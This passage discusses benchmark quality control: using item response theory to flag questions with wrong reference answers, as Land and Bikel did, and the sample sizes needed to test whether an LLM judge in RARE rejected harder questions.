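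Item response theory can help remove wrong questions while keeping hard ones. Stronger models match the reference answer more often when a question is hard but sound, and less often when the reference answer is wrong. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, with the upper limit *d* set to 1 and then to 0, and flag the question if 0 fits better. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 made these classifications by combining the judgments of several strong models. The method works best with answers from many models of different strengths, which the builder of a small company benchmark is unlikely to have.

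In RARE's human check, reviewers found no fault in 59 of the questions the judge had rejected and 108 of those it had accepted. Running the same systems on both groups would show whether the judge had rejected harder questions. With so few questions, the groups' scores would have to differ by about 16 points or more to rule out chance as a likely explanation. With 400 questions in each group, a gap of about 7 points would be enough.
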